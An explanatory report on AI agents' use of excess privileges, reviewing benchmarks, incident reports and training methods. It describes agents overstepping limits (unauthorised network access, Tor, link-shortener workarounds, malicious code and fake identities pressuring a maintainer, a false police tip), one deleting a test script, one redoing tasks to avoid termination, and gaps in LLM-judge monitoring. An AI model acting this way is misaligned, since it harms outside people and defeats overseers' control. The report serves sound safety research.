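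The narrow tools' error messages indicated temporary faults, though an agent that tried each tool once would see three errors in a row and might reasonably suspect a problem with the whole narrow route. In the enrolment task, the adviser's system returned a "momentarily unreachable" error with a request to retry. The agent, running on Qwen3-4B, forced the entry with the administrator's tool instead.

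GPT-5.2's choices are hard to attribute to a lack of understanding, because it was one of the two models that had judged every tool sufficient. A model may recognise a suitable narrow tool when asked about it and still abandon it while working on a task.

### A system administrator with root access

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for attempts to gain power and found much less misconduct. They gave seven models root access (full administrator rights) to a simulated Linux server. In each run, an agent worked through ten maintenance tasks, with up to 25 turns for each. They looked for actions that gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what the task required. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself permanent, passwordless root access.

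The researchers varied two kinds of pressure. Some agents read that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and some read that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Agents received both messages, only the first, only the second, or neither, and these four conditions covered 2,800 tasks in total.

A language model acting as judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of the 51, which lowers the rate to 1.4%. The threat of termination did not increase the rate of flagged tasks. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither message, 7 with only the threat, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. These counts are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking.

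Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could detect power-seeking by telling one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to acquire extra privileges and to keep going despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect power-seeking when an agent is explicitly told to pursue it, but an agent that gained access quietly while doing ordinary work might be harder to catch.

The human check of the tasks that the judge had passed was also limited. Reviewers found no misses in the first 51, then checked an unstated number more. The final estimate assumes that all 2,749 passed tasks were harmless. But finding no misses in 51 tasks still allows a miss rate of up to 5.7% at 95% confidence, or about 157 missed tasks, which is nearly four times the number confirmed.

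Some flags may also have had little to do with power. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, but it often saw the name of a later task in the queue, invented the details and started work. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination. The reason was clearer for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70% and openly wrote that it wanted to stay above the threshold.

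### Why the rates differ

GPT-5.2 is the only model in both studies. It chose a broad tool too early in 9.7% of ToolPrivBench tasks, but its corrected power-seeking rate in SysAdmin was 1.5%. The studies measure different acts:

| | ToolPrivBench | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Three narrow and three broad tools | Full control of one server |
| What counts | Using a broad tool while a narrow one remains untried | Gaining control or resources that the task does not need |
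| Source of pressure | Temporary errors | Difficult tasks and, in half the runs, a threat of termination |
| Method of scoring | A fixed rule | A language model's judgement, with human checks |

Azarm and colleagues also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice. One example is `sudo`, which Linux administrators routinely use to run other commands with higher privileges. Azarm and colleagues suggest that future work could include these cases to obtain an upper bound on power-seeking. ToolPrivBench would count a comparable choice if a narrower tool was available.

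The categories differ too. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that would have tested its work. SysAdmin scored this as gaming the test, not as power-seeking, because it assigned each action to only one category. For least privilege, it still matters why the agent was able to delete the script.

Both studies found more problems when agents had difficulty with a task. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks also contain more commands that the judge might flag, which could explain much of this gap. ToolPrivBench provides clearer evidence of the effect of failure because it records the agent's choices before and after each narrow tool failed.

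A rate of 1.4% per task can still matter in a long deployment. If the cases were independent, about 13% of ten-task runs would contain at least one case. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the studies' percentages are poor estimates for current agents.

### Access that AISI granted on purpose

Incidents during testing show what more capable agents have done with real access. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes one. The agents in the test had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

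AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, although so few runs could easily miss a rate of several per cent.

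This was mainly a case of broad permission. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. No agent broke out of AISI's test environment, but one used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions.

In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably contributed to the behaviour, as they appear to have done in OpenAI's July incident. But some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

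An agent might target real people because it mistakes them for part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by recreating the evaluation in simulated environments. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mistaken beliefs therefore do not explain all of its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

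### Access by mistake and ways around a limit

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the company's own tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that believed those instructions could have mistaken a real system for a simulated one.

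Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. A later search of roughly 481 million records found the fourth again but no others as severe. These totals don't give a rate comparable to Mythos 5's 21%, because many of the agents may have had no internet access or no reason to misuse it.

A separate review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four categories of less serious actions. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude sent an invented tip to the police. An agent that can fill in web forms needs no further permission to send such a tip.

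The other three categories involve getting past a limit. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around restrictions on its tool for fetching web pages. These actions are closer to access-seeking than choosing a broad tool in ToolPrivBench is, because every tool there was available from the start. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

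The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Removing internet access would have protected the software maintainer in AISI's case, whatever Mythos 5 preferred. If an agent can get around a limit, developers need to fix the limit as well as narrow the agent's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

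AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A better-behaved agent would still help when a limit is missing or faulty, as it was in Anthropic's four incidents.

### Rewarding the narrow tool

The simplest way to influence an agent's choice is to instruct it. In some ToolPrivBench tests, the researchers used a prompt to instruct the agent to prefer tools with minimal permissions, and to retry a tool or try a similar one before using a more powerful one. This reduced over-privileged tool use, but less so after narrow tools failed.

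Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their over-privileged tool use. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's over-privileged tool use fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to reject. Every ToolPrivBench request is legitimate, so this training offers little guidance on which of six permitted tools to use. A company can't assume an agent that refuses to steal data will also avoid reading more data than it needs.

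The researchers then trained models on the choice itself. They began with 1,994 examples of careful tool use, each with written reasoning about permissions. Reinforcement learning followed on 1,199 other tasks, using group-relative scoring. The main part of the reward depended on the route the agent took:

| Route | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Tries every narrow tool, then uses a broad one | 0.3 |
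| Uses no broad tool and does not finish | 0.1 |
| Uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one | −1 |

A smaller adjustment discouraged long answers and inefficient attempts. Unlike an outcome reward, this reward differs for two agents that reach the same result with different access.

The numbers also determine when a broad tool becomes worthwhile. Suppose an agent has tried all three narrow tools and thinks that another narrow attempt would succeed with probability $p$. If it stops when that attempt fails, it can expect $p+0.1(1-p)$. Using a broad tool earns 0.3, so the broad tool is better only when

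$$p+0.1(1-p)<0.3$$

which means that $p$ is below about 22%. Before the agent has tried every narrow tool, a broad one is never worthwhile, since even an unfinished task earns more than −1.

After training, Qwen3-8B's over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. The rate was 39.71% for the smaller Qwen3-4B and 18.93% for a version of it designed to reason at length. Other skills declined little, and the largest reported loss was about three points, for Qwen3-4B on a test of tool selection.

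At least the reasoning version needed the opening examples. When the researchers skipped them and went straight to reinforcement learning, its reward collapsed to nearly zero. They think the untrained model had too little practice with tool calls over several turns to find ways to succeed.

These results show that training can substantially change which access agents choose, but the change does not carry over completely to new tasks. The reasoning model's reward came close to its maximum during training, so it must have misused broad tools less often there than on the test. At the test's misuse rate of 18.93%, its average reward before the small adjustment would have been only about 0.62, even if it had completed every other training attempt perfectly.

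### Charging for gained power

The ToolPrivBench reward depends on a label for each tool, which developers have to supply. Attainable utility preservation, the penalty from Turner's 2022 dissertation, instead measures how an action changes what the agent could do next. In simplified form, the agent's reward becomes

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

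$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The other terms use $n$ auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ estimates how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after taking the action, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ estimates the same after doing nothing. The setting λ determines the size of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has to correct a spelling mistake and could take an administrator's access token first. The auxiliary goals are to edit another repository, add a user and change a password. The value the agent could achieve for each goal is 0.1 without the token and 0.9 with it. If λ is 0.5, taking the token reduces the reward by 0.4. Correcting the mistake with the editing tool has almost no effect on the other goals, so the agent receives almost no penalty. In the access model, the 0.4 is added to the cost $c$ of seeking access.

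The attainable utility preservation penalty would miss most of what ToolPrivBench measures, because it discourages an agent from gaining power but not from using power it already has. In the enrolment task, the agent already has the administrator's tool, and using it once barely changes what the agent could do afterwards. The ToolPrivBench reward covers the use of broad tools but does not cover gaining access through a tool that the developer has labelled as narrow.

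The penalty for gaining power works better when the agent starts with little access. On a SysAdmin server, an agent with permanent root access could already give itself a permanent password, so doing so might hardly increase its measured power. If its root access expired at the end of the task, the same password would extend its power into later tasks, and the penalty could be large. Narrow initial permissions would also limit the damage the agent could do.

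The formula also penalises losses of ability, because an agent that destroys its options may have damaged something that people need. Handing back the administrator's token would therefore reduce the reward by the same 0.4. A version for permissions would have to count only gains, or exempt the return of access.

A developer would still have to estimate the values $Q_i$, which is much harder for an agent on the open internet than in a small simulation. Turner tested the method in grid worlds and in SafeLife, a more complex grid-based game, not on language models that use office software. The labels in ToolPrivBench are cruder, but they already work in training.

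Prices for borrowed permissions are a third signal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that earlier schemes of this kind relied on people wanting to save their budgets, partly because overspending could lead to an audit. An agent does not fear an audit and has no inherent reason to save, so a developer would have to include the price in whatever the agent optimises rather than just show it to the agent.

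### A goal or a habit of tool choice

After training, an agent might have learned the goal of keeping its access small, or it might have learned two simpler habits: avoiding tools with suspicious names and retrying whatever fails. Several of the broad tools have names containing words such as "admin", "force" or "override", although the researchers kept the descriptions neutral. In both training and testing, the narrow tools failed once and then worked. The two habits would therefore earn nearly full reward in training and do well on the test.

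The improvement on new tasks shows that the models learned more than a list of correct answers, but not whether they learned the goal or only the habits. In one test, a user asked for a correction to an article's publication time, and the publishing system returned an error. Before training, Qwen3-4B used an administrator's override. After training, it reasoned that a regular user might not have such privileges, submitted a correction request, and retried when that request timed out. This written reasoning doesn't show whether it learned the goal either, because the opening examples had trained it to write this kind of reasoning.

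Qwen3.5-397B wrote those examples, but it chose broad tools too early in a third of its own tests. It could describe the better behaviour but did not reliably choose it. The same was true of Mythos 5, which attacked people it said would come to harm.

Changing the agent's options would give better evidence. The predictions below cover an agent with only the two habits and one that wants to keep its access narrow while still finishing the task.

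| Change to the test | Only the two habits | Goal of keeping access small |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names so that the narrow tool sounds powerful | Picks the broad tool | Reads the descriptions and picks the narrow tool |
| Make the narrow tools fail permanently | Keeps retrying | Reports the fault or uses the least powerful tool that works |
| Let the agent return an unneeded permission | Keeps it | Returns it |
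| Leave a password where the agent can find it | No clear prediction | Ignores the password if its own tools suffice |

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* does not include these tests. Its training tasks also never required a broad tool, because the narrow tools always worked on the second call. An agent that had learned never to use a broad tool would therefore have earned the same reward as one that could judge when one was necessary.

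A habit is enough for some purposes. A company whose agent handles the same kinds of requests every day benefits if the agent retries a failed tool, whatever the reason. The reason matters when the agent meets an unfamiliar route to more access, such as a link-shortening service that gets around a restriction. The two habits would not lead the agent to avoid that route, because it has no label or suspicious name.

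Even a goal of using broad access only as a last resort might not have prevented AISI's incident. In the runs with the faulty prompt, the agent believed that no permitted route remained, which is when the ToolPrivBench reward favours a broad tool. The reward gives no special credit for stopping and reporting the problem. Training would need to add that credit, or an agent could learn to try every narrow option and then exceed its limits.
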